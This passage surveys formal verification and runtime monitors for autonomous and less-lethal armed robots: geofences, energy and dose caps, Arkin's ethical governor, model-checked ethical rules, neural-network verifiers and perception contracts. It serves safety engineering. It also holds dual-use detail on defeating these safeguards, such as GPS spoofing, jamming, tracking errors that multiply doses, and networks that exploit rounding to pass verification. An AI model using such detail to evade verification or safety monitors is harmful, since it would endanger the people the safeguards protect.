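The safety argument is another induction. Suppose the robot is in a state from which a simple fallback, such as braking, is safe. The monitor passes a command on only if the fallback would still be safe afterwards, and otherwise it triggers the fallback. The robot therefore always has a safe fallback available. The argument doesn't depend on how the network chose its command, so only the monitor and the fallback need proof. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, provided that it can't bypass the monitor.

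Mitsch and colleagues describe a method, ModelPlex, that derives such monitors from the proofs themselves. Each monitor compares successive sensor readings and checks whether the verified model could have produced the change. It can therefore detect unsafe commands and some broken assumptions, such as a person moving faster than *V*. But by then the guarantee may no longer hold, and the robot can only brake, possibly without enough room to stop.

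A monitor can also correct a command instead of replacing it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter that does this on the VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet used for experiments. The pilot banked to 75 degrees and turned hard towards forbidden airspace with the nose down. The filter kept the jet out, pulled it up before it dropped below the minimum altitude, and held the load on the pilot to 4 g. It returned control once the jet was flying away at a safe height. The test is demanding because the limits can conflict. A harder pull avoids the ground more reliably but puts more strain on the pilot.

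The fallback can be a person. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a test aircraft flown by a neural network. If the network violates any of several limits, a safety pilot takes over. An armed robot acting on its own has no safety pilot, so its fallback has to be automatic.

Robots driven by large language models are an extreme case of unverified control. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) had a language model issue low-level commands to steer a robot to a goal. Reachability analysis calculates a set containing every state the robot could reach, and a plan is safe if that set contains no unsafe state. The researchers built these sets from recordings of past behaviour, so they did not need an explicit physical model, but the recordings have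 to be representative. Recordings made on dry floors with cooperative people offer little basis for a guarantee about a robot that someone is shoving across wet grass.

### A geofence for drones

In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite this incident in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* to argue for Safeguard, a NASA monitor that keeps drones inside a geofence, or virtual boundary. An ordinary geofence usually shares the autopilot's processor and sensors, so one fault can disable both. Safeguard is a separate box with its own positioning system.

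Before a flight, the operator loads the area the drone must stay in and any zones it must avoid. Safeguard continuously estimates how far the drone would travel if its motors lost power at that moment. When the boundary is only that far away, Safeguard sends a signal to terminate the flight. It sends a warning somewhat earlier, so the autopilot has a chance to turn back.

NASA's team wrote formal specifications for the main functions and proved many of their core sub-functions correct, but only for exact real numbers, while the flight computer uses rounded ones. One method for deciding whether the drone is inside a zone draws a line outward from the drone's position and counts how many times the line crosses the zone's edge. The team proved that the test for a single crossing is correct but considered a complete proof of the method quite difficult. They therefore tested the code on 500 shapes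 with 200 points each, and checked that any point on which the code and the specification disagreed lay very close to an edge.

Young, Dill and colleagues report the flight tests in *SAFEGUARD*. In one series, a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary while Safeguard only recorded its signals, and there were no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a road junction, and the warnings made it back away three times. When the team then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warning, the termination signal forced the drone to land before it reached the zone. Wind remained an open problem because it changes how far a drone travels after termination.

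Position readings add further uncertainty. A drone flying at 8 m/s that updates its position once a second moves 8 metres between updates. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, also working on geofences at NASA, included such delays and position errors in their model and proved several of the resulting formulas by machine. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on drones, adds that an attacker can feed a geofence a false position by faking GPS signals.

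Deciding what an armed drone should do after the termination signal is harder. Cutting the motors is acceptable over an empty field, but a 5-kilogram drone falling 30 metres onto a crowd would land with almost 1,500 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. A parachute would help, but it adds weight and needs height to open.

Landing is a sensible fallback for a drone only if it can detect what is underneath it. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a report from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 of them attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River. Almost 350 were lost, but nobody was hurt.

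Small drones also have little capacity to spare for a monitor. Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version of Safeguard would weigh about 230 grams, roughly as much as a small consumer drone. TII lists limited computing power, unpredictable AI models and unreliable radio links among the obstacles, and warns that monitoring becomes much harder as a fleet grows. It suggests adding machine learning to the monitoring system, which might detect more faults. But if the learned part can override the simple monitor, engineers must again trust software they cannot verify.

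### Robots that may touch people

Factory robots that work beside people are the closest civilian parallel to a less-lethal weapon, because their designers expect some contact and try to limit the harm. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification, sets contact limits for different parts of the body, and a 2024 draft of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 includes limits on force, pressure and energy.

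Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a monitor that enforces energy limits on a robot arm. They took the limits for blunt contact from the ISO draft and most of those for sharper shapes from injury experiments. Some of their limits, in joules, are:

| Body part | Blunt contact | Edge, person clamped | Edge, person free to move |
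|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

These energies are small. An apple weighing 100 grams reaches 0.11 joules after falling 11 centimetres. In one of the team's tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms at the point of contact, so the blunt limits correspond to speeds of about 0.23 m/s for the face and 0.87 m/s for the chest.

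The monitor plans one short step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be during that time. If they could touch, it determines whether the arm might trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. It allows the step only if the arm's energy stays below the relevant limit. Otherwise the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm starts at rest, so by induction it always has a verified way to stop.

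Distinguishing trapped people from free ones makes the robot much more useful. In simulations based on recordings of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks, an arm whose monitor made this distinction completed 93 percent of the movement it would have made without a monitor. A monitor that prevented all contact while the arm was moving allowed only 59 percent.

In physical tests, the team also measured the force of clamping contacts for four shapes and five body parts, testing each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contacts, the team had the arm strike a pendulum and used the pendulum's swing to determine how much energy it had received, which also stayed below the limit every time. These tests strongly support the model of the robot, but they are weaker evidence about the effects on people, because the team used instruments in place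 of human bodies and the limits for sharp contact assume that human skin behaves like an animal's dewclaw.

Other work in this field is less careful about the link between energy and injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review, finds that most papers published since ISO/TS 15066 mention limiting a robot's energy only in general terms, often without stating the limit. *ContactRL* (2025) puts an energy monitor around a learned controller to keep contact forces below 50 newtons. But an energy limit guarantees a force limit only if the engineer has assumed a stiffness for whatever the robot hits. In the ISO draft's formula, force is the square root of twice the stiffness times the energy, so at equal energy a body part four times as stiff is hit with twice the force.

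This monitor's structure would suit an armed robot, but its limits would be too low. They are meant to prevent pain as well as injury, whereas many less-lethal weapons work by causing pain. A 30-gram projectile travelling at 80 m/s carries 96 joules, 60 times the blunt limit for the chest. A projectile within that limit would have little effect through a coat. Designers would need a second table with higher limits, showing where serious injury begins for each body part, and they cannot injure volunteers to measure them.

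### A monitor for an irritant dispenser

The toy spray controller described earlier lacked a cap on each person's total dose. To add one, suppose a robot keeps a record for each person, with a running total *c* of the irritant it has released at them, in grams. A learned controller requests a release of *q* grams. The monitor has three rules:

- When a new person appears, open a record with *c* = 0.
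- If *c* + *q* ≤ *L*, permit the release and add *q* to *c*.
- Otherwise, refuse.

The invariant is that no record exceeds the limit *L*. Every record starts at 0, so the invariant holds when a record opens. Suppose it holds before some request. If the monitor refuses, nothing changes. If it permits the release, the new total is *c* + *q*, which the monitor has checked is at most *L*, and the other records stay the same. The invariant therefore holds after the request and, by induction, after any number of requests. With a limit of 4 grams and sprays of 1.9 grams, the robot can spray someone twice, and the monitor refuses the third request.

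The proof is about records. It applies to people only if the nozzle never releases more than *q*, the monitor counts each release against everyone the spray could reach, including bystanders, and each person has only one record.

The last assumption is the weakest. If a man the robot has sprayed twice runs behind a van, the tracking software may take him for someone new when he comes out and start another record for him with a total of 0. If he ends up with three records, including the first, he may receive up to 3*L*. In the example, he could receive six sprays, totaling 11.4 grams. The theorem would still be true because each record would be below the limit.

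Some tracking errors are more dangerous than others. If the software mistakes two people for one, they share a single allowance and each receives less than the limit. If it swaps the records of a man who has been sprayed and a woman who hasn't, he can receive a second full dose. A cautious design should therefore merge records by default when identities are uncertain.

One such design starts each newcomer at the highest total on any record that has gone out of view. A returning person's starting total is then at least the amount the robot has already released at them, so the limit holds even if the robot doesn't recognize them. However, after one person has received the full dose and left, the robot can't spray any newcomer. The design also doesn't prevent swaps between people who remain in view.

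The most reliable version limits the robot's total release during an incident to *L*, without keeping a record for each person. Engineers could enforce this physically with a tank that holds only *L* grams. The robot would be a poor weapon against a group, but nobody could receive more than *L* from it, however badly its cameras recognised people.

Several robots need a shared total of the dose each person has received, and errors can occur when they read it simultaneously. Suppose someone has received 2 grams and two robots each request 1.9 grams at the same moment. Both read the total as 2, calculate 3.9, and spray, which brings the actual total to 5.8 grams. To prevent this, each robot must reserve its dose in the shared record before spraying, and the record must accept only one reservation at a time. A robot that loses its radio link must hold fire, so jamming the link can disarm the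 fleet.

### People who resist or run

A person who fights back or flees puts pressure on the assumptions behind all these guarantees.

| Proof | Assumptions under strain | How someone resisting or fleeing could break them |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety (Mitsch and colleagues) | Nobody moves faster than *V*; the brakes deliver at least *b* | Charges at the robot, or pushes it from behind |
| Geofence (Dill and colleagues) | The drone travels no further than predicted after termination | Damages it with a stone, or grabs it |
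| Language-model control (Hafez and colleagues) | Past recordings represent how the robot will behave | Shoves or drags a robot whose recordings contain no struggles |
| Contact energy (Thumm and colleagues) | The robot can track the body; no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s; nobody moves into a painful contact; the robot knows every surface that could trap someone | Lunges, covers the sensors, or falls against a parked bicycle |
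| Irritant limit | Each person keeps one record | Runs out of view, changes jackets, or hides in a crowd |

The errors can be large. Suppose engineers set *V* to 1.6 m/s for the wheeled robot in the earlier example, and someone runs towards it at 6 m/s from just over 3.1 metres away. They collide after about 0.4 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s. Or suppose the factory arm is moving at the speed permitted for contact with a face, and a person's head comes towards it at 1.6 m/s. Relative to the head, the arm then has about 7 joules of energy, some 65 times the limit.

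In a factory, such events are rare accidents, because workers generally want to avoid the robot. An armed robot is most likely to use force when someone is resisting or running, so the assumptions fail most often in the encounters the guarantee is meant to cover. Months of uneventful patrols would provide little evidence about those encounters.

Engineers can choose more pessimistic values, such as a *V* of 10 m/s, and accept a robot that keeps its distance and often stops. They can also have the robot hold fire whenever its monitor detects a broken assumption. Such a robot would not spray a person who was running faster than its model allowed or whom it could not identify. Some buyers would see that as a defect, but without it the robot could spray people whom the proof does not cover.

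## Verified rules for using force, and the perception they depend on

A cap on the dose limits how much force a robot can use on one person. Other rules must determine whether it may use force at all, such as a rule that it must never fire at a child or at someone near a drop. Since the 2000s, computer scientists have written such rules in formal logic, and some have proved that a program always follows them. But the program detects children and drops only through the robot's sensors, so the robot can follow every rule and still shoot a child whom its camera software has classified as an adult.

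### A governor between the decision and the weapon

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed a rule-checker for armed robots with US Army Research Office funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack. It is a kind of runtime monitor whose rules come from the laws of war and the mission's orders.

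Each rule has a type and a condition. One prohibition applies when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Obligations come from a human commander, and one of them requires attacks on enemy convoys. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor makes four checks:

1. Is the robot certain enough about what the target is?
2. Is the attack free of every prohibition?
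3. Does at least one obligation to attack apply?
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm within the limit for a target of this importance?

A single "no" blocks the attack, and the robot carries on with its mission. Holding fire is therefore the default.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation, on a drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that spared both buildings, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi. The figures for weapon effects and tolerable harm were hypothetical. The simulated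 drone also identified its targets correctly, and the designers acknowledged that expecting this in a real war was a major assumption.

These runs show that the program worked as intended in a few situations, but they don't prove that it will in others. In a survey of the field, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) points out that designers of a rule-based governor must decide in advance which rules it needs, so it copes badly with situations they did not foresee. Nallur also doubts that any known governor can judge whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin's prototype does calculate an answer, but it relies on tables of numbers that people entered.

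Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Department of Defense would use the design. UNODA (2017), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, contains Arkin's estimate that ethical software of this kind was probably "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. His more recent work relies on measurement. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scoring scheme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They accept that nobody can directly prove that a weapon acts ethically, so they break that claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that evidence can settle. They collect the evidence by simulating many variants of a mission.

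Arkin's governor intervenes only when the robot proposes lethal force, and lets non-lethal responses through. If the software classes pepper spray as non-lethal, the governor would not check its use. A less-lethal robot would therefore need a governor that requires permission for every use of its weapon.

The second change is to require positive evidence that force is permitted. A prohibition blocks an attack only if the sensors detect the thing that triggers it. If they miss the hospital, the governor does not apply the prohibition. A rule against shocking anyone when the robot detects a drop within three metres would fail in the same way. It is safer to let the robot fire only if it has confirmed flat ground for three metres around the person. If a parked car hid some of that ground, the robot would not fire. The drawback is that the robot would often be unable to fire because it lacked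 a clear view.

### Checking every combination of beliefs

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and other British-based researchers have gone beyond demonstrations and proved that a program follows its ethical rules. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes a program they wrote to make the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. The program keeps explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans, so an engineer can look up why it did something. In normal flight it follows the rules of the air. If its plans run out or stop working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan is labelled with the ethical principles it might violate, and each principle has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

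In one scenario the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and the planner offers three options:

| Option | Principles at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), collision with an airport worker (3) |
| Go straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The program compares the worst violation of each plan, and here it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares the number of violations at that rank and then at lower ranks. When the aircraft is short of fuel, for example, landing on an empty road and landing in a field with power lines both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4. The field also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, so the program picks the road.

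For the proof, the researchers used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the drone's evasive turns. A model checker explored every case in which the intruder might appear or vanish at any moment and each plan might succeed or fail. One of the four properties it proved runs roughly as follows:

*At all times, if the program believes that its chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, it also believes that every other untried plan risks either that or hitting an aircraft.*

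The program ranks hitting an aircraft as worse than endangering the ground, so it accepts danger to the ground only when its information indicates that no better option is left. Each proof covered 54 states and took under half a minute on a desktop computer.

The search can be exhaustive because the program reasons about yes-or-no beliefs instead of raw sensor values. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that other software turns the sensor readings into these beliefs, such as whether fuel has fallen below a threshold. The researchers list every belief that could arrive from outside the program. For each belief, the model checker follows one branch in which it arrives and another in which it doesn't.

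For an armed robot, the list might have five beliefs: the person is near a drop, is in water, may be a child, has already received the maximum dose, and is attacking someone. Each can be true or false, which makes 32 combinations. A checker could confirm that the robot fires only when the first four are false and the fifth is true. Twenty beliefs would make about a million combinations at each step. That is still manageable for a single decision, but the number grows quickly over a sequence of decisions.

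Researchers have used the method on other machines. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies it to a governor with a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each option. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger and ranks its options by Asimov's three laws. Three options make three pairs, and each comparison can favour either option or neither, which gives 27 combinations for each law. The model checker searched the combinations and confirmed that the robot broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only when every other option broke the first or second. *Formal Raising* (2026) mentions later work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking on a drone whose surroundings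 change.

### Obeying the wrong rule

A program can follow its ranking perfectly even when the ranking is wrong. The paper on the unmanned aircraft accidentally provides an example, because its printed program listing for the brake failure reverses the ranks, from 4 for damage to the drone itself down to 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, that ranking would send the drone into the other aircraft. The reversal is presumably a misprint, since the drone in the scenario turned left, but a model checker could prove just as easily that the program obeys the reversed ranking.

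Dennis and Fisher describe a subtler case in which a smart home had to respond to a fire at night. The researchers gave it the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology that allows some actions with both good and bad consequences, but only if the bad consequence is not the means to the good one. The program scored people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. People could find their way out only if the lights were on, so the program treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people approving such a system would have missed the problem, and the original researchers could not agree on how to fix it.

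The same condition would rule out most uses of pepper spray. The spray stops an attacker largely by hurting him, so a bad consequence is the means to a good one. A designer who wanted the robot to use its spray would have to drop the condition or score pain as zero, as if it weren't bad. Either choice is a moral decision, and proving that the program follows its rules doesn't help the designer make it.

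Dennis and Fisher recommend checking that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, and that it does the right thing in scenarios where people agree on the answer, such as always evacuating a burning house. The second kind of check would have caught both the lights and the reversed ranks, but it can't settle cases where people disagree or cases that nobody thought to write down.

### Whether the beliefs are true

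Even with the right rules, the proof shows only that the program never chooses an option it believes to be worse than another available one. It does not show that the belief is true. The abstract of *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges this limit with the phrase "to the best of its beliefs".

Fisher and colleagues defend the limit on two grounds. Nobody can model the real world perfectly, so no proof can cover every effect of an action. People also judge each other in a similar way, by asking whether someone used the available information competently and tried to avoid harm. Their example is a robot that searches rubble for earthquake survivors. They proved that the robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If a survivor is buried where the sensors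 can't reach, the robot leaves that person behind, but Fisher and colleagues call it "innocent" because it made the best decision it could.

This is a reasonable standard for a rescue robot, and it has some value for an armed one. Regulators certifying an aircraft usually just assume that its pilot will try to fly safely, whereas engineers can check the equivalent assumption about a machine. It would be useful to know that a police robot will never shock someone it believes to be on a ledge. But the robot could still shock a man on a ledge, and cause him to fall, if it believed he was on level ground.

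In the staircase case described earlier, the fault could enter before the verified program runs. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that plans reach the program with their ethical labels already attached. In the aircraft prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each scenario. On a real robot, other software would have to produce the labels from camera images. If the cameras miss the stairs, "shock" arrives without the label "may cause a fatal fall". The program then compares it with, say, a spray that might drift onto bystanders, and picks the shock, even though every property that the model checker proved still holds.

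Missing information can also lead to false confidence. The aircraft program infers that "all is well" whenever it does not believe that its brakes have failed, so a broken brake sensor would look the same as working brakes. Arkin's prohibitions would fail in the same way if the sensors missed a hospital.

Fisher and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether the program chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. If engineers assume that the rescue robot's sensors always detect people, they can prove the stronger claim that the robot either finds the survivor or leaves an area that really is empty. For an armed robot, someone has to justify the corresponding assumption about cameras, and the software that interprets camera images is usually a neural network.

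### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into outputs such as a score for each possible label. Each unit in each of its layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. Neural-network verification takes a region of possible inputs and calculates bounds on the outputs for every input in it, including untested ones.

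A network with two hidden units is enough to show the method. Let *x* be a person's position in metres to the right of the robot's aim, so that positions to the left are negative. The first unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get the person's distance from the aim. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1.

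- A first pass bounds each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the claim.
- The verifier then splits the region at zero. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1.

Both halves satisfy the claim, so it holds for the whole region. But every unit may need such a split, and 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations of "zero" and "not zero".

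In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that made problems of that size practical. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. One property they tested was that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers could define this property exactly, with "directly ahead" as a range of angles, because the networks have only five inputs, all of them distances, angles or speeds.

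Verification tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and seven finished, on 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extra ones. In a typical problem, the tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two steps of the example above, bounding and splitting, and runs them on graphics processors.

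The competition problems still include the aircraft networks from 2017, along with much larger ones such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Network size alone is a poor measure of progress because a tool may handle a huge network over a tiny region of inputs and fail on a small network over a large region. Competition scores are also a poor measure because they compare each tool with the best one on the same problems, so a tool can score 100 on a set without solving all of it. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. NNV, one of the competing tools, has a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

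The property usually verified for image classifiers is local robustness. The engineer takes one photograph and allows each pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and the verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same for every resulting image. Such a proof is useful because changes too small for people to see can fool image classifiers. But it covers only images that are almost identical to the original. If a person in the photograph turns around or puts up a hood, many pixels change a great deal and the proof no longer applies.

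A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the network's labels are correct. If the network labels a photograph of a child "adult", a verifier may well prove that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label.

### When rounding breaks the proof

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. One common format keeps about seven significant digits, and near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often use whichever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different results on different machines.

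In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof of robustness. A verifier had declared image classifiers robust around certain images, but they found altered images within the verified region that the classifiers got wrong. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also showed that even if a verifier widens its bounds to allow for rounding in its own calculations, those bounds may not cover what the network does on the machine that runs it.

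A mild version of the problem occurred in the competition. When a tool reports that a property fails, it has to supply an input that violates the property, along with the network's output for that input. For some tools, the output was missing or differed from what the organisers' standard software produced, so the organisers ignored all the reported outputs and recalculated them.

For an honestly built network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when two labels have almost equal scores, so an engineer can require a margin between the scores that is larger than any plausible error. A network designed to exploit these errors is much more dangerous, because it could pass verification in the laboratory and misbehave on the robot. One defence is to use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order as long as no number grows too large for its format. Another is to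 verify the exact calculation that the robot's chip performs, and to repeat the proof if the chip changes.

### Why "child" has no definition in pixels

Even with perfect arithmetic and much faster verifiers, an engineer could not ask for a proof that the network always recognises children. A verifier needs the property written as a formula over the network's inputs, which here are pixels. The formula would have to distinguish every possible image of a child, in any clothing, posture and light, from every other image. Such a formula would itself recognise children, making the network unnecessary.

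A deeper obstacle is that the image may not contain the answer. In law, whether someone is a child depends on a date of birth. At a distance in poor light, a tall girl of 17 and a woman of 18 can produce identical images, so no function of the image can be right about both. The same problem arises with "this person is on a ledge". A man photographed from the front, with a low wall behind him, may have a lawn or a ten-metre drop on the other side, and the image does not show which, although that determines whether a shock will kill him.

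The aircraft networks avoid this problem because their inputs are already physical quantities. A separate system measures the other aircraft's distance and angle, and the proof assumes those measurements are correct. When the input is a camera image, the network has to extract such quantities itself.

Engineers usually rely on labelled photographs instead of a definition of "child". People decide which images show children, and the engineers test how often the network agrees. This can produce a good estimate of the error rate on similar photographs, but the result is statistical, and the labellers' mistakes carry over into it.

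### Perception contracts

A more promising approach is to prove that the robot is safe as long as its perception is not too wrong, rather than prove that its perception is right. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues do this with "perception contracts". They start with a controller that would be safe with perfect information. They work out how much error the perception system introduces, then prove that the vehicle stays safe if the error remains within a specified band. The article compares this to driving with a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit.

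A launcher for blunt projectiles could use the same idea. Suppose that its projectile is too dangerous at less than 5 metres, and that the camera's estimate of distance is never off by more than 0.5 metres. If the robot fires only when the estimate is at least 5.5 metres, the true distance is at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5 metres. This proof works for any network, however large, because it relies only on the 0.5-metre limit on the error.

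The band depends on conditions. If fog widens it to 2 metres, the robot must not fire unless the estimate is at least 7 metres. So the robot also has to recognise fog, or use the wider margin all the time. Mitra's team can give a statistical guarantee of how well a particular network's estimates stay within the band. They have used the method to prove the safety of lane-tracking systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. When the article appeared in early 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on a drone landing on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft later that year. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told the magazine that working out the uncertainty in their own estimates would be one of the biggest challenges.

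Contracts suit quantities that someone can measure afterwards, such as distance, including the distance from a person to the nearest visible drop. A contract about visible drops gives no protection from one hidden behind a wall. Whether someone is a child is harder to check, so a designer could use height instead and forbid the robot to fire at anyone who might be shorter than 1.6 metres. If the height estimate can be off by up to 10 centimetres, the robot could fire only when the estimate is at least 1.7 metres. Engineers could prove that the robot follows this rule whenever the error stays within that limit. The rule would also protect many short adults, but it would leave tall 14-year-olds exposed.

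### One wrong reading in a thousand

Because the guarantee on the network is statistical, the estimate will sometimes fall outside the band. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 uses of the projectile launcher, and that each time it makes the robot fire at someone who is too close. The rule itself is proved correct and the software follows it every time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* uses is

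1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance of at least one violation is about 10 percent after 100 uses and passes 50 percent after 693. After 2,000 uses it is about 86 percent, and the average number of violations is two. A police force with 40 such robots would reach 2,000 uses in a year if each robot fired about once a week.

For a 99 percent chance of no violation in 2,000 uses, the error rate must be at most about one in 200,000. By the same rule of thumb used for deaths in testing, testers could be 95 percent confident of that rate if they saw no errors in about 600,000 independent readings. Testing the error rate is far easier than testing a weapon's fatality rate, because a robot can repeatedly estimate distances to people without firing at anyone. As with the paired staircase sensors earlier, the robot could also be required to have a second, independent range sensor with the same error rate agree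 with the first, which would cut the chance of a violation in 2,000 uses to about 0.2 percent.

Both calculations assume that trials are independent, which is doubtful. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 600,000 frames in less than six hours, but if it takes them all on one sunny afternoon, they provide almost no evidence about fog or headlights. Errors in service also tend to cluster, because whatever causes a sensor error once is likely to cause another a minute later. Clustering makes the chance of getting through 2,000 uses without a violation better than the formula suggests. The average is still two, so the violations that occur are more likely to happen on the same foggy night.

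## Injury and death data for less-lethal weapons

Only data on people exposed to less-lethal weapons can show how likely someone is to survive them, even if the robot's perception works and every spray, shock and projectile stays within its proved limits. There is plenty of data on minor injuries but very little on the risk of death. Many sources also lack the total number of people the weapon was used on, which is the figure a guarantee needs most.

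### From a bounded output to an injury

A conducted electrical weapon fires two barbed darts on wires and sends pulses of current between them. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can injure someone. The current may disturb the heartbeat or break down muscle. A dart may pierce an eye or let air into the chest. The person may also lose muscle control, fall and suffer a fatal head injury. A timer verified to stop the current after exactly five seconds limits how long the current flows, but does not affect where the darts land or how hard the ground is.

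The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) sets out the US military's official procedure for studying these effects. It grades injuries by the care they need. Index 0 covers self-aid or help from a comrade, index 1 covers resuscitation and emergency care, and index 2 covers hospital treatment such as surgery. The "risk of significant injury" described earlier uses index 1 as its threshold and counts only harm that a weapon "directly" causes. The instruction does not define "directly", so it is unclear whether the measure includes injuries from falling down the stairs after a shock.

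A second scale, from 1 to 9, grades how much is known about a weapon's effects. At level 1, scientists have only a theory. Level 4 requires studies in small animals, level 7 involves people or substitutes for them under tightly controlled conditions, and level 9 includes data from operational tests and real use. No weapon has to reach any particular level. A board of medical and safety officers reviews the evidence before major purchasing decisions, but it only advises. A weapon could therefore enter service with little evidence about its effects, as long as the reviewers had recorded that limitation.

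The Active Denial System, which heats the skin with millimetre waves to drive people away, is the best example of the procedure. LeVine and Rutigliano (2015), in *U.S. Military Use of Non-Lethal Weapons*, describe its development from inside the US military. Air Force researchers noticed in 1988 that the waves made people recoil. They then tested the waves on rats, on small patches of skin on volunteers' backs, and finally on volunteers' whole bodies at the intended range. By 2015 the volunteers had undergone more than 12,000 exposures in realistic tests. The researchers also worked out how long an exposure had to last to burn someone, and the designers built controls to prevent burns. LeVine and Rutigliano give the risk of significant injury as 0.009 to 0.1 percent.

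This weapon suits formal verification unusually well because its danger depends largely on exposure time, which a controller can count, and the researchers measured the dangerous exposure times in advance. Few other effectors have an output that can be linked to injury so easily.

### What a record without deaths can show

The rule that *n* uses without a death put the risk below about 3/*n* has a short derivation. If each use kills with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no deaths in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

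1. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
2. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

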